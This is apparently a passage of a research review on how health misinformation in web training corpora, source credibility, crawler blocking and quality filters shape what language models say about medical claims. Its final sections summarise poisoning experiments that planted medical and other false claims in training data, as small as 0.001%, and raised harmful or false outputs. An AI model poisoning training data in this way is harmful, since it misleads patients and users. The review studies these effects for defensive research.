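The number of documents endorsing a claim mostly reflects how much people write about the topic. Dolma has an estimated 46,000 documents that link vaccines to autism, but these are only 31% of the documents that take a position, which implies that about 100,000 reject the link. For magnet therapy, it has only 330 supporting documents and about 170 opposing ones. If models reproduce the frequencies in their training data, they should make more errors about magnet therapy than about vaccines and autism, because fewer documents debunk magnet therapy than support it.

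None of the three models with open corpora denied the claims about fluoride or magnet therapy, which had the highest support ratios across the corpora. Jia and colleagues also scored each answer 0 for denial, 1 for neutral and 2 for support, and added the scores for the two forms of each question. The totals had a rank correlation of 0.28 with the support ratio and −0.20 with the raw count.

They then split the claims into halves by each measure:

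| Average score (0 to 4) | Lower half | Upper half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo, split by support ratio | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| OLMo, split by count | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Alpaca, split by support ratio | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| Alpaca, split by count | 1.33 | 0.67 |

The ratio is the better predictor in both models, but the evidence is thin, and the researchers call neither correlation strong. With 12 claims, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation of at least 0.28, positive or negative, more than a third of the time. Each half contains six claims, so OLMo's increase from 0.33 to 0.67 is a total difference of two points, which could come from a single answer changing from denial to support. Alpaca's difference is six points, which is harder to dismiss.

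A correlation would not show that the corpus caused the errors either, because a myth that is popular across the web is likely to be popular in every corpus and in the data used for instruction tuning. In the abbreviation test, the models' accuracy on 147 pairs of abbreviations and meanings correlated at 0.56 to 0.72 with how often the pair appeared in a corpus. That is much stronger evidence that frequency affects what models learn, but the correlation was no higher for a model's own corpus than for the others.

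The models are also small and old. Larger LLaMA models in the same study were better at abbreviations that rarely appear in the corpus, so a modern system might learn more from a few good documents about a neglected treatment. All 12 claims were false or disputed, so a model that denied every claim would have scored perfectly. The test therefore can't show whether a model distinguishes true claims from false ones, which calibration requires.

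### Which sources carry the false claims

Jia and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the supporting documents in Dolma into nine types of source, based on their web addresses and first 5,000 characters. Most came from commercial health sites, personal blogs and news articles, and very few came from peer-reviewed research, clinician forums or medical encyclopedias. The researchers suggest that these findings could guide further filtering before a model is used in clinical settings.

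The effect of filtering also depends on where the opposing documents came from. The study does not report this, so the worked example's assumption that low-credibility sources supply only 20% of them is untested. If blogs and news sites also publish most of the debunking, removing them could leave the support ratio roughly unchanged.

Source type is also a crude measure of credibility. The "news article" category includes MedPage Today, which reports medical research for clinicians, and would also include a site that invents cures. Dropping whole categories would remove other kinds of health knowledge. Research publications were the largest source for clinical abbreviations, with a median share of 46% in one test set and 33% in the other. But patient forums supplied 61% of the sampled documents that used "Abx" for antibiotics, and personal blogs 36% of those that used "trach" for tracheotomy.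 A model trained only on journals might perform poorly on text written by patients and nurses.

### Reputable sites that block AI crawlers

Publishers influence the mix of sources before any developer filters it. Developers collect web text with crawlers, programs that download pages automatically. Publishers can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay away, but developers can ignore the request. If reputable publishers make such requests more often than unreliable ones, and developers honor them, unreliable sites will make up a larger share of the training data than they otherwise would.

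Reputable news sites block AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. In *Is Misinformation More Open?*, Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones and 9.1% of the misinformation ones barred at least one AI crawler entirely. The reputable share was 23% in September 2023. By May 2025, 48% of reputable sites and 3% of misinformation sites barred the crawler of Common Crawl, a web archive that supplies many open corpora.

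An earlier count by Brewster, Fishman and Glick (2024), *AI Chatbots Are Blocked by 67% of Top News Sites*, similarly found that 67% of 414 highly rated sites blocked AI chatbots, compared with 9% of low-rated sites, though the low-rated group had only 23 sites. NewsGuard, which published the count, rates news sites and licenses its data to AI companies, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

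Robots.txt files may overstate how open misinformation sites are, because some sites refuse to serve pages to named crawlers. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues tested this by sending requests under the name of ClaudeBot, Anthropic's crawler, and about a quarter of the sites in each group appeared to block them. The researchers did not examine any training data. Some blocked text may also reach developers through licensing deals, which many publishers want.

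Health publishers may behave differently from newspapers. Zyte's *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), a survey by a company that sells web-scraping services, found that 14% of 100 healthcare sites restricted AI crawlers, compared with 22% of wellness sites and 5% of pharmaceutical sites. Zyte did not rate the sites' credibility, and the difference between wellness and healthcare sites could be due to chance if the wellness sample was also about 100 sites. Still, the figures show no gap like the one in news.

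In the earlier worked example, the support ratio was 31%, and 61.4 of every 100 documents came from credible sources. If credible publishers withdrew 60% of their documents and the others withdrew 9.1%, the ratio would rise to 42%. If credible publishers instead blocked at the healthcare rate and the others at the wellness rate, it would fall slightly, to 30%. Blocking by news sites could make a corpus noticeably worse on claims that people mostly argue about in the news, such as vaccines and autism, but have almost no effect on claims about supplements.

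### What blocking removes from a corpus

Blocking AI crawlers has affected existing corpora less than the news figures suggest. Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025), in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, took FineWeb-Edu, a large corpus of educational web text, and removed every document from sites that blocked AI crawlers as of January 2025. This cut the number of tokens by 8%. The sites that lost the most documents were mainly in news, science and health. The share of news articles fell and the share of personal blogs rose, but the overall mix changed little.

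One reason is that Common Crawl obeys a site's robots.txt only at the time of each crawl, so pages it saved before a site began blocking stay in the archive. Developers can remove these pages, as Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus*. They applied current blocks to old crawls in the pretraining data for their open models, which removed more tokens from English text than from text in other languages. Where developers keep the old pages, blocking mainly affects recent material. A corpus could have plenty of reputable reporting on the vaccine debates of 2015 and much less on the CDC's rewritten autism page of November 2025.

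Republishing also reduces the loss. Fan and colleagues searched for documents that shared a run of 50 tokens with *New York Times* articles. Removing the blocked sites reduced the share of such documents only from 0.354% to 0.267%, largely because other sites had reprinted the text. These copies appear under the reprinting site's domain, so a filter or tag that relies on domains would classify them by the wrong publisher.

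Fan and colleagues also trained models with 1.5 billion parameters to test the effect of removing the blocked sites. General knowledge barely changed, but the models became less resistant to claims altered to mislead them. In another test, they took models trained without the blocked sites and restored the blocked medical pages during a final annealing stage. In the model trained on 1.7 trillion tokens, this raised accuracy on questions about biomedical research from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on a set of public-health and science claims from 44.5% to 46.9%. Restoring blocked math and science pages instead raised the second score to 45.6%, which suggests roughly how much such scores vary by chance. In the model trained on 100 billion tokens, restoring the medical pages lowered the first score by 0.4 points and raised the second by 0.6. The medical pages probably helped the longer-trained model a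 little, but the tests did not measure confidence.

Paywalls skew the mix further. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* (2026) reports researchers' warning that chatbots typically have access only to open-access or other public scientific articles, which make up 30–50% of published studies. Abstracts are often free even when the article is not, so a model may learn a trial's headline result without the full discussion of its weaknesses, which reviewers rely on to grade the certainty of evidence.

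## Whether quality classifiers detect credible sources

Developers usually filter crawled web pages with a quality classifier. If the classifier's scores followed source credibility, this filtering would already be a form of source weighting. Studies of this question examine the classifiers themselves, so their results mostly concern which documents reach a model, not what the model later says about health.

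### How a quality classifier works

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The developer picks a fairly small set of documents as examples of good text and draws a random sample from the crawl for comparison. Software converts each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its wording and subject. A simple model, often logistic regression, learns to tell the two sets apart and then scores the rest of the crawl. The developer keeps the highest-scoring fraction. The model has to use little compute because a crawl can contain billions of pages.

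With equal numbers of examples from each set, an ideal classifier of this kind would give a document $x$ the score

$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{good}}(x)}{p_{\text{good}}(x) + p_{\text{crawl}}(x)}$$

where $p_{\text{good}}(x)$ is the probability of drawing that document from the good examples and $p_{\text{crawl}}(x)$ the probability of drawing it from the crawl. Truth does not appear in the formula. A false claim lowers a page's score only if such claims are rarer among the good examples than in the crawl, and only if the classifier can recognize them. That is hard for a simple model, since "vaccines cause autism" and "vaccines do not cause autism" share most of their words.

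### What three classifiers count as good

OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web data by its resemblance to well-regarded text, namely Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes. According to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the filter cut 45 terabytes of Common Crawl text to 570 gigabytes. OpenAI also upweighted the reference collections directly, so GPT-3 was trained on Wikipedia about 3.4 times but on less than half of the filtered crawl.

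The GPT-3 filter had a soft threshold, which *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) explains. For each document, the software draws a random number from a Pareto distribution and keeps the document if the number exceeds $1 - s(x)$. If the distribution starts at zero, the chance of survival is

$$(2 - s(x))^{-\alpha}$$

where a higher $\alpha$ makes the filter stricter. At $\alpha = 8$, the strictest setting in that paper's experiments, a document that scores 0.9 has a 47% chance of survival and one that scores 0.1 has a 0.6% chance. Some low-scoring pages therefore get through by luck.

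*DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) filters web pages with fastText, a text classifier. Half of the classifier's examples of good text came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic dataset of instructions and answers for training chatbots, and half were popular posts from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms. The researchers chose this combination because models trained on the resulting top 10% of pages did best on general benchmarks, ahead of versions that used Wikipedia or a GPT-3-style mix as good examples. They also tried keeping the top 20% of pages by PageRank, which scores a page by the links that point to it. This was the nearest thing in their comparison to filtering by reputation, and it did slightly worse than no quality filter at all. However, the benchmarks did not test whether models reject health myths.

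Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, selected web pages with a grading scheme instead of a set of good examples. They had Meta's Llama 3 70B rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small model on 410,000 of these ratings and used it to score 15 trillion tokens of web text. The pages that scored 3 or more became FineWeb-Edu, a dataset of 1.3 trillion tokens.

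FineWeb-Edu's grading prompt gives points for relevance to school subjects, coherence, clear writing and suitability for teaching children, but none for accuracy. To earn the top mark, a page must also be free of "complex content". Penedo and colleagues targeted grade-school and middle-school level so that Llama would not favor highly technical pages such as research abstracts. This could disadvantage a journal abstract about probiotics relative to a simply written guide from a supplement shop. The disadvantage may be small, because a page can earn three points even if its concepts are too hard for schoolchildren. Models trained on FineWeb-Edu also predicted academic papers better than models trained on the unfiltered text.

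*Where Does the Signal Live?* (2026) adapts the same scheme to medicine by changing the intended readers to medical students and health professionals. A page earns points for medical information, low noise, specific and dense content, coherent structure, and expert synthesis or practical guidance. Accuracy is still not a criterion, so a well-organized guide that overstates the benefits of probiotics could plausibly score high.

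### How the GPT-3 filter scored reliable and unreliable news

A filter that targets something other than accuracy could still select accurate text. Wikipedia's editors correct many errors, for example, so pages that resemble Wikipedia might be more reliable than average. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) tested this on a replica of the GPT-3 filter, which they built from the published description because OpenAI had not released the original. The replica correctly separated reference text from random crawl pages about 92% of the time.

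The researchers then scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets with high factuality ratings and 7,700 from outlets with low ones. The scores of the two groups were statistically indistinguishable (p = 0.085), and the samples were large enough to rule out a big difference. The researchers used the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. With this many articles, p = 0.085 corresponds to a gap of about 2 percentage points. So at any threshold, the shares of articles that passed from the two groups would have differed by about 2 points at most.

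In the earlier example on vaccines and autism, a lenient filter that kept 50% of the documents from credible sources and 48% of the others would lower the support ratio only from 31% to 30.5%. The same 2-point gap matters more when the filter is strict. Keeping 10% of the credible documents and 8% of the others would lower the ratio to 28%, while the reverse would raise it to 34%. The published p-value doesn't show which group scored higher.

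Some high-scoring articles contained health disinformation. One claimed that the German government was starving unvaccinated people to death, and the filter gave it 0.93 out of 1. Another, which referred to a "so-called 'pandemic'" and to government psychological operations, scored 0.98. A student newspaper's friendly profile of a graduating senior scored 0.001.

Subject and style had a much clearer effect on the scores. Among 10,000 opinion pieces from school newspapers, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food. Doubling an article's length added 9 points, and using "I", "we" or "you" subtracted 5. In a set of English exam essays, the average score was 0.74 for essays on whether advertisements exaggerate and 0.04 for essays on whether understanding ideas matters more than learning facts. The filter's scores had a correlation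 of only 0.12 with the human graders' marks. If the same patterns hold for health text, a patient's first-person account of side effects would score lower than a long, impersonal product guide, regardless of which was more accurate.

The test is limited because factuality ratings describe outlets, and outlets with low ratings also publish accurate articles, which would narrow any difference between the groups. The articles were also general news rather than health coverage specifically. The filter is old, and no one appears to have repeated the test on the DCLM or FineWeb-Edu classifier.

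The closest recent evidence comes from Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*. They had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia, telling it to keep every fact and add none. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and 6 to 7% of the pages rose above the usual threshold. Average scores from two Nvidia classifiers rose more. A customer's review of a chocolate and rose tea went from 0.52 to 2.76 after the rewrite turned "I" into "a user" and added a heading. FineWeb-Edu rounds scores to whole numbers before applying its threshold of 3, so the rewritten review would pass.

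This experiment changed the style of pages but not their accuracy, so it can't show how the classifiers treat false claims. It does show that a publisher could raise a page's score without improving its evidence. A supplement shop could do this cheaply with a chatbot, and might do it unintentionally if it uses one to write its product pages.

### Why filtering still improves models

Classifier-based filtering usually raises benchmark scores, but Nait Saada and colleagues found that a common explanation, that it selects more text like the good examples, is mostly wrong. A developer who uses medical journals as the good examples therefore can't count on getting text with a journal's virtues.

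The researchers trained models with 350 million parameters on smaller and smaller top-scoring fractions of a web corpus, using five different sets of good examples. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. If the filter had been selecting text like the good examples, the models should also have become steadily better at predicting those examples. For every set except the one made of ARC-Easy questions, prediction improved at first and then got worse. For two of those four sets, strict filtering could leave a model worse at predicting the good examples than a model trained on the unfiltered corpus.

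The reason is that $s(x)$ depends on a ratio, so a document can score high because it is common among the good examples or because it is rare in the crawl. Suppose the good examples are journal articles. A plain-language page from a health agency might be equally likely to appear in either set, and so score 0.5. A supplement page written in dense biochemical language might be a quarter as likely as the agency page to appear among the journal articles but a fortieth as likely to appear in the crawl. It would score 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.025), or 0.91. These numbers are invented, but they show how a classifier could give a higher score to the page that is less typical of journals.

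According to Nait Saada and colleagues, the filter is good at removing bad text, by which they mean text that is badly formatted, noisy or uninformative. Much of the web fits that description, which would explain why filtering helps even when the remaining text doesn't resemble the good examples. But a fluent, well-organized page that repeats a health myth isn't bad text in this sense. If a filter removes the same proportion of pages as spam from each side of a dispute, the support ratio doesn't change.

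Text that more closely resembles the good examples isn't necessarily better for training a model. In another experiment, the researchers used a filter to build a set of good examples large enough to train on. A model trained on this set answered 50.1% of test questions correctly, while a model trained on the top 1% of the crawl, ranked by similarity to that set, answered 53.8%. The set was filtered web text, so the result may not hold for a collection such as medical journals, and the experiment didn't measure accuracy on disputed claims.

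### Asking a model to rate medical accuracy

A scorer can rate accuracy directly. The largest attempt in medicine is TheBlueScrubs, which Felipe, Garcia and colleagues (2025) present in *TheBlueScrubs-v1, a comprehensive curated medical dataset derived from the internet*. They started with SlimPajama, a deduplicated version of the RedPajama corpus, and used a simple classifier to pick out 11.5 million medical documents containing 25 billion tokens. Llama 3.1 70B then rated each document from 1 to 5 on medical relevance, on precision and factual detail, and on safety and ethical standards.

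The prompt for rating precision told Llama to evaluate the "factual accuracy of the details provided" and to return only a number. In about 20% of cases the researchers could not extract a rating, so they switched to averaging the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each. For example, if Llama gave a 70% probability to a rating of 5 and 30% to a rating of 4, the document received 4.7.

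About 68% of the documents received the top mark for precision, and the mean was 4.61. This could mean that most medical text online is accurate, or that Llama gives high marks to anything that sounds medical. The published checks don't show which explanation is right. Three clinicians reviewed 60 documents but rated only relevance and safety. The researchers left out precision because it was hard to evaluate consistently "without reference material", which Llama also lacked.

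Llama's relevance ratings rose fairly steadily with the clinicians'. Its safety ratings agreed less closely with theirs, and it missed a few documents that at least one other rater had scored 2 or lower. A sample of 60 would also be too small to certify a corpus of this size. Even if reviewers had checked precision in all 60 documents and found no errors, the true error rate could have been as high as about 5%, or more than half a million documents.

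Researchers may already be able to run a better test by comparing Llama's precision scores for pages that support a link between vaccines and autism with its scores for pages that reject one. Jia and colleagues estimated that RedPajama contains 19,000 documents that support the link, and some of these are probably in TheBlueScrubs, which includes the ratings of every document. No one appears to have published this comparison.

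Felipe and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 2 billion tokens from the dataset. They removed documents with a safety score below 4 and gave priority to medically relevant ones, but did not select for precision. For comparison, they trained the same model on 2 billion tokens from the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), an established medical dataset. Across the ten medical tests in their final table, average accuracy was:

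| Model | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 67.5% |
| Trained on TheBlueScrubs | 67.9% |
| Trained on UMLS | 64.3% |

Training on TheBlueScrubs gave better results than training on UMLS, mainly because training on UMLS made the model worse. TheBlueScrubs improved on the original model by 0.4 points, which could easily be chance. The researchers did not use the precision score to choose the text, so the experiment doesn't show whether that score is useful. It also didn't measure confidence.

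### When one model grades the next model's data

Using Llama to judge accuracy is circular because Llama learned about medicine partly from the same kind of web text it is rating. If it absorbed a myth, it may rate pages that repeat the myth higher than pages that correct it. A model trained on the selected pages would then be more likely to repeat the myth.

A simple model shows how this could develop. Suppose the judge's confidence in a claim equals the support ratio $R$ in its own training data. It keeps documents that endorse the claim with probability $R$ and documents that oppose it with probability $1 - R$. The new support ratio is

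$$R' = \frac{R^2}{R^2 + (1-R)^2}$$

For vaccines and autism, the ratio, which Jia and colleagues estimate at 31% in Dolma, would fall to 17%. If a model trained on the result then graded the next corpus in the same way, the ratio would fall to 4%. For the claim that fluoridated water raises cancer risk, the same two rounds would raise the ratio from 61% to 71% and then 86%. Each round strengthens the view that began with a majority, even a small one, so the process would also erase the uncertainty on an open question.

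Real judges should do better than this, because a large model can hold more accurate beliefs than the average of its training data, and post-training may improve its answers further. But the circularity does the most harm when the judge is wrong, which is also when a developer most needs an independent check. New evidence is a particular problem because the judge may have been trained on outdated advice. For example, a judge trained on official advice from early 2020 could have marked down accurate pages saying that COVID-19 is airborne.

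Checking one model's ratings against another's is only a partial solution. Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi (2026), in *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?*, cite an audit in which nine language models rated the credibility of web domains. The models' ratings correlated at 0.79 with one another but only about 0.50 with human experts' ratings. Models that agree with each other more than with experts probably share some mistakes. GPT-4o's broad agreement with Llama in TheBlueScrubs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from clinicians would be.

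Developers have a strong reason to train small models on a large model's ratings, because small models can score text much faster. Llama took roughly 5,200 chip-hours (27 days on eight high-end chips) to rate 25 billion tokens, while the small FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 600 times as much text in 6,000 chip-hours. Felipe and colleagues trained a small model on Llama's safety ratings, and it separated documents that Llama rated unsafe from the rest with an AUC of 0.96, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That figure measures agreement with Llama, including on any document that Llama rated wrongly.

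### Rating the domain or the text

A judge could instead look up evidence before it rates a page, or a developer could rely on human ratings of publishers. Eldifrawi and colleagues built a system that searches Google for evidence on news and other articles, then has Llama 3.3 70B compare each article with the evidence. The rating depends less on what Llama learned in training, but it now depends on which pages the search returns, so the system still needs a way to decide which sources to trust.

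Human ratings of domains avoid the circularity and take little work to apply, because one rating covers every page on a site. However, a new site has no reputation to rate, and old sites change. Eldifrawi and colleagues used their article ratings to predict the factuality ratings that Media Bias/Fact Check had given to 300 domains. When they gave full weight to articles from the newest year, half weight to those from the year before and less to older ones, accuracy rose from 90% to 95%. By their count, errors fell from nine to four, so the evidence is modest, but it fits the idea that a domain's rating mainly reflects its recent work. A pretraining corpus can contain decades of pages from one domain, and today's rating may not be accurate for the older ones.

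Raters also disagree. *Language-Agnostic Modeling of Source Reliability on Wikipedia* (2024) compared Media Bias/Fact Check with the list of sources that English Wikipedia's editors have assessed. Only 272 of the 1,156 sources on Wikipedia's list had a Media Bias/Fact Check rating, and the two sets of ratings were only weakly aligned. Wikipedia's editors list Media Bias/Fact Check as generally unreliable. Gururangan and colleagues' test took its outlet labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, so errors in those ratings could have hidden a real difference between the two groups of articles.

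Classifiers that rate text can separate a good page from a bad one on the same site, but their ratings depend on how they were trained to recognize unreliable text. In *TRACE*, Chandra, El Filali and colleagues (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to rate the reliability of articles. They began with publisher ratings from three organizations, including NewsGuard and Media Bias/Fact Check. Few articles had low ratings, so they created more low-rated examples by damaging the text and multiplying the publisher's score by a penalty. The penalty was 0.50 for changing or deleting numbers and 0.62 for cutting the endings off words, although cutting endings leaves most facts intact.

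An article from a publisher rated 0.9 would therefore get 0.45 with altered numbers and 0.56 with mangled grammar. The model could score well on such data by learning to detect damaged writing. It explained 78% of the variation in ratings for publishers it had not seen in training, but the test articles had been treated similarly. Altered numbers are the closest of these changes to a well-written falsehood. If the reported share of young children who get diarrhea with probiotics is changed from 8.9% to 3%, the sentence still reads well, and a scorer can detect the change only if it has access to the correct figure.

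The two approaches therefore tend to fail on different pages:

| Page | Domain rating | Text rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Polished false claim on a low-rated shop's site | Drops it | Keeps it unless the scorer knows the claim is false |
| The same claim on a new site | Has no rating to apply | Keeps it unless the scorer knows the claim is false |
| The same claim on a highly rated site | Keeps it | Keeps it unless the scorer knows the claim is false |
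| Correct but clumsy answer on a low-rated forum | Drops it | May drop it because of its style |

The CDC's rewritten autism page belongs in the third row. It would probably pass a domain-rating test, but a scorer that had learned the earlier scientific consensus might give it a low score. Requiring pages to pass both tests would remove more false claims than either test alone, but it would also remove correct pages that failed only one. Many of those would be first-person posts by patients on sites with no reputation for accuracy.

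## Training runs that filter, upweight or add health text

The most direct test of source weighting is to compare similar models trained on different versions of a corpus. No published run appears to have varied source credibility and then tested the models on contested health claims. Of the closest runs, some select medical text by other criteria and test the models on exams, some add false medical text, and others compare filtering with adding text on a different subject.

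### Selecting medical web text

*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) contains the most direct comparison of medical datasets. Essential AI labeled 24 trillion tokens of web text by subject, page type, reasoning depth, technical correctness and other properties. It pretrained a 2.3-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens of general web text that passed the DCLM filter, then annealed four copies on 80 billion tokens each from different datasets. One copy got more of the same general text, and another got TheBlueScrubs, the medical dataset that Llama rated. The third got medical pages chosen by their labels, and the fourth got only the pages from that set that also passed the DCLM filter.

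| Text used for annealing | CareQA | MedMCQA | MedQA | PubMedQA | MMLU medical |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General web text | 26.9% | 31.6% | 25.9% | 70.6% | 31.0% |
| TheBlueScrubs | 25.1% | 32.2% | 25.3% | 69.2% | 25.7% |
| Labeled medical pages | 27.7% | 32.5% | 28.1% | 67.0% | 29.5% |
| Labeled medical pages that passed the DCLM filter | 31.5% | 32.7% | 30.1% | 68.6% | 39.2% |

The standard errors are between 0.6 and 2.1 points. Using the labels alone did not clearly beat general web text. Adding the DCLM filter, which reduced the medical pages from 433 billion tokens to 205 billion, noticeably improved three of the five scores. That filter selects text that resembles instructions and simple explanations, so the gain may come more from clear writing than from accuracy.

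TheBlueScrubs did worst overall, but it was at a disadvantage. It has only 24 billion tokens, so training went through it more than three times, while the other datasets were large enough to supply new text throughout.

Of the labels in this experiment, technical correctness came closest to selecting for truth. Essential AI used labels from a language model, Qwen2.5-32B, to train a faster labeling model. The researchers compared Qwen's labels with those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On random web pages, agreement was 0.88 for a page's broad subject but only 0.52 for technical correctness, the lowest of the twelve categories. The medical filter also combined several labels, so the exam scores don't isolate the effect of the correctness label.

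*Where Does the Signal Live?* compares the criteria separately, using French medical web text. The researchers trained encoders on 20 billion tokens each. An encoder learns to fill in missing words from the text on both sides, and developers mostly use it to find medical terms or classify documents. The researchers tested the encoders on seven such tasks and scaled the results on each task from 0 for the worst configuration to 100 for the best.

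| Training text | Average scaled score |
| --- | --- |
| Research text from PubMed, translated into French | 38 |
| All medical web pages | 45 |
| Pages with an educational score of at least 4 out of 5 | 59 |
| Biomedical and clinical subjects only | 64 |
| Pages with at least 10% medical terms | 78 |
| Educational score of at least 4 and at least 10% medical terms | 81 |

PubMed is a US government database of biomedical research, so the first two rows come close to comparing a credible source with the open web. The credible source did no better, but the standard errors for both rows are about 15 points, and translation may have made the research text less useful.

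The best single criterion was medical-term density, the share of a page's characters that belong to medical terms. It does not measure accuracy. If "vaccines" and "autism" count as medical terms, the false sentence "Vaccines cause autism" has a density of 67%, and the true sentence "Vaccines do not cause autism" has 50%. The criterion suits an encoder, which learns little medicine from filling in ordinary words, but the result does not show which claims a chatbot would make.

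The researchers also had language models rewrite pages in denser medical language, with instructions not to invent facts. Training on the best model's rewrites improved the encoders more than training on the original pages did. But a faithful rewrite keeps a page's false claims, and it may remove the stylistic cues a model could have used to identify the source as a shop or a blog.

### What exam scores leave out

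Medical exam questions mostly cover facts on which sources agree, and the correct answer is listed among the options. A model gets full credit for ranking that answer first, however small the margin. Two models that each answer 39 of 100 questions correctly would get the same score even if one were 39% confident in every answer and the other 95% confident. The first would have an expected calibration error of 0 and the second 0.56.

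An exam of this kind also can't include a scientifically open question, because no option would be correct. PubMedQA allows "maybe" as an answer, but each of its questions is about what one study found, not how strong the evidence is overall. Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* that MedQA and PubMedQA mainly test recall.

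Using small models is another limitation, because most of Essential AI's scores on four-option tests were only slightly above the roughly 25% expected from guessing. A model that barely recognizes textbook facts is poorly suited to studying subtler differences, such as whether it is less sure about probiotics for older children than for younger ones.

### The costs of filtering

Earlier experiments showed that filtering can remove useful medical text along with low-quality text. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) pretrained 28 models with 1.5 billion parameters each. For some models, they removed one type of source at a time from the Pile, an open corpus. Then they fine-tuned each model to answer questions and compared it with a model trained on the whole corpus.

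Removing PubMed, about 15% of the corpus, lowered performance on biomedical questions by 5.8%, while removing Common Crawl, about 27%, lowered it by 4.6%. PubMed was therefore more useful per token, but the open web also contributed a lot. Across all subjects, removing Common Crawl lowered performance four times as much as removing PubMed. Keeping only reputable medical sources would probably remove biomedical knowledge as well as false claims.

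Longpre and colleagues also tested a quality filter on C4. Dropping the lowest-scoring 9% of the text improved performance on biomedical questions by 6.1%, but dropping 54% improved it by only 1.7%. The filter gave low scores to technical writing, including PubMed text. These performance differences are uncertain because the researchers could not afford many repeated runs. For example, removing Wikipedia, just 2% of the Pile, raised scores in one category by 7.2%, which is hard to explain except as noise.

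*An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* found a similar pattern with a filter like GPT-3's. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, so stricter filtering did not mean less training data. The filters discarded between 41% and 93% of documents. As the filter became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell, and accuracy on PubMedQA fell especially suddenly. The share of text resembling PubMed abstracts had started to decline at a slightly less strict setting. This suggests the filter was discarding research writing because it looked different from the web pages used as examples of good text.

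The age of the text also matters. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web text collected up to 2013, 2016, 2019 or 2022 and tested them on news, Twitter posts and scientific papers from different years. The models did worse the further the training text was in time from the test text, whether it was older or newer, and fine-tuning on text from the same year as the test did not fully make up the loss. None of the tests covered health advice, but a credibility filter that happened to favor older pages could lead a model to give older recommendations, and later training might not fully correct this.

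More compute may reduce both the benefits and the drawbacks of ordinary quality filtering. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) reports that filtering appeared to stop mattering as training compute increased, though the researchers still expect it to matter when compute is scarce. Their experiments did not include source weights or post-training.

That result may not extend to false claims. A large model can learn to predict garbled text without this affecting the rest of its output, but under frequency matching, more training only brings its confidence in a myth closer to the support ratio.

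### Adding false medical text

In the opposite experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues made medical misinformation 0.001% of a model's training data. According to Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions to adversarial prompts then increased by 4.8%, while scores on standard language benchmarks did not change.

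This is good evidence that a small amount of false text can affect medical answers, but weaker evidence about how much it would affect patients. Artsi and colleagues don't give the rate of harmful completions before the change, and ordinary questions might produce fewer of them than adversarial prompts do. The experiment measured harmful text but not confidence.

The dose is realistic, because ordinary web corpora contain about as much false text on a single subject. If the 46,000 Dolma documents that support a link between vaccines and autism average 500 tokens, they make up 0.001% of the corpus. Dolma differs in also containing about twice as many documents that reject the link.

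Adding medical misinformation did not change scores on the exam benchmarks, so removing it probably wouldn't either. A credibility filter could therefore make a model's health answers safer without raising those scores, and a developer who used them to choose filters would have no reason to adopt it.

A change in benchmark scores can also be misleading. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) continued pretraining a 9-billion-parameter model on text containing a false fact about the spleen. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam, fell by 8.0 points. A matched model trained on true statements lost nearly as much (the two differed by only 0.2 points), so almost all of the drop came from the extra training rather than the falsehood. Experiments on health text need a similar matched control.

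Tian and Rizoiu also tested whether a false answer affects decisions that depend on it. They trained eight models, with 0.5 billion to 48 billion parameters, on false statements about capital cities. When asked directly, the models preferred the false capital in 96% to 100% of cases. In a game where a fixed rule picked a city based on the model's yes-or-no answers, training on the false statements raised the share of false picks by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Some models ranked the true capital first but still gave answers that led to the false one. The same model could therefore give inconsistent answers to a patient who asks whether a remedy works and one who asks for a treatment plan.

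A second experiment used real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts said that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police had actually taken legal action against 183 people for various reasons and charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. After training on 100 false passages, 15 of 36 model answers stated that people had been arrested for arson, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. The models often failed to reproduce the number but still repeated the claim about arson arrests. Similarly, a model trained on an exaggerated figure for probiotics could fail to reproduce the percentage but still tell parents that the capsules work at any age, an error that a test for the false figure alone would miss.

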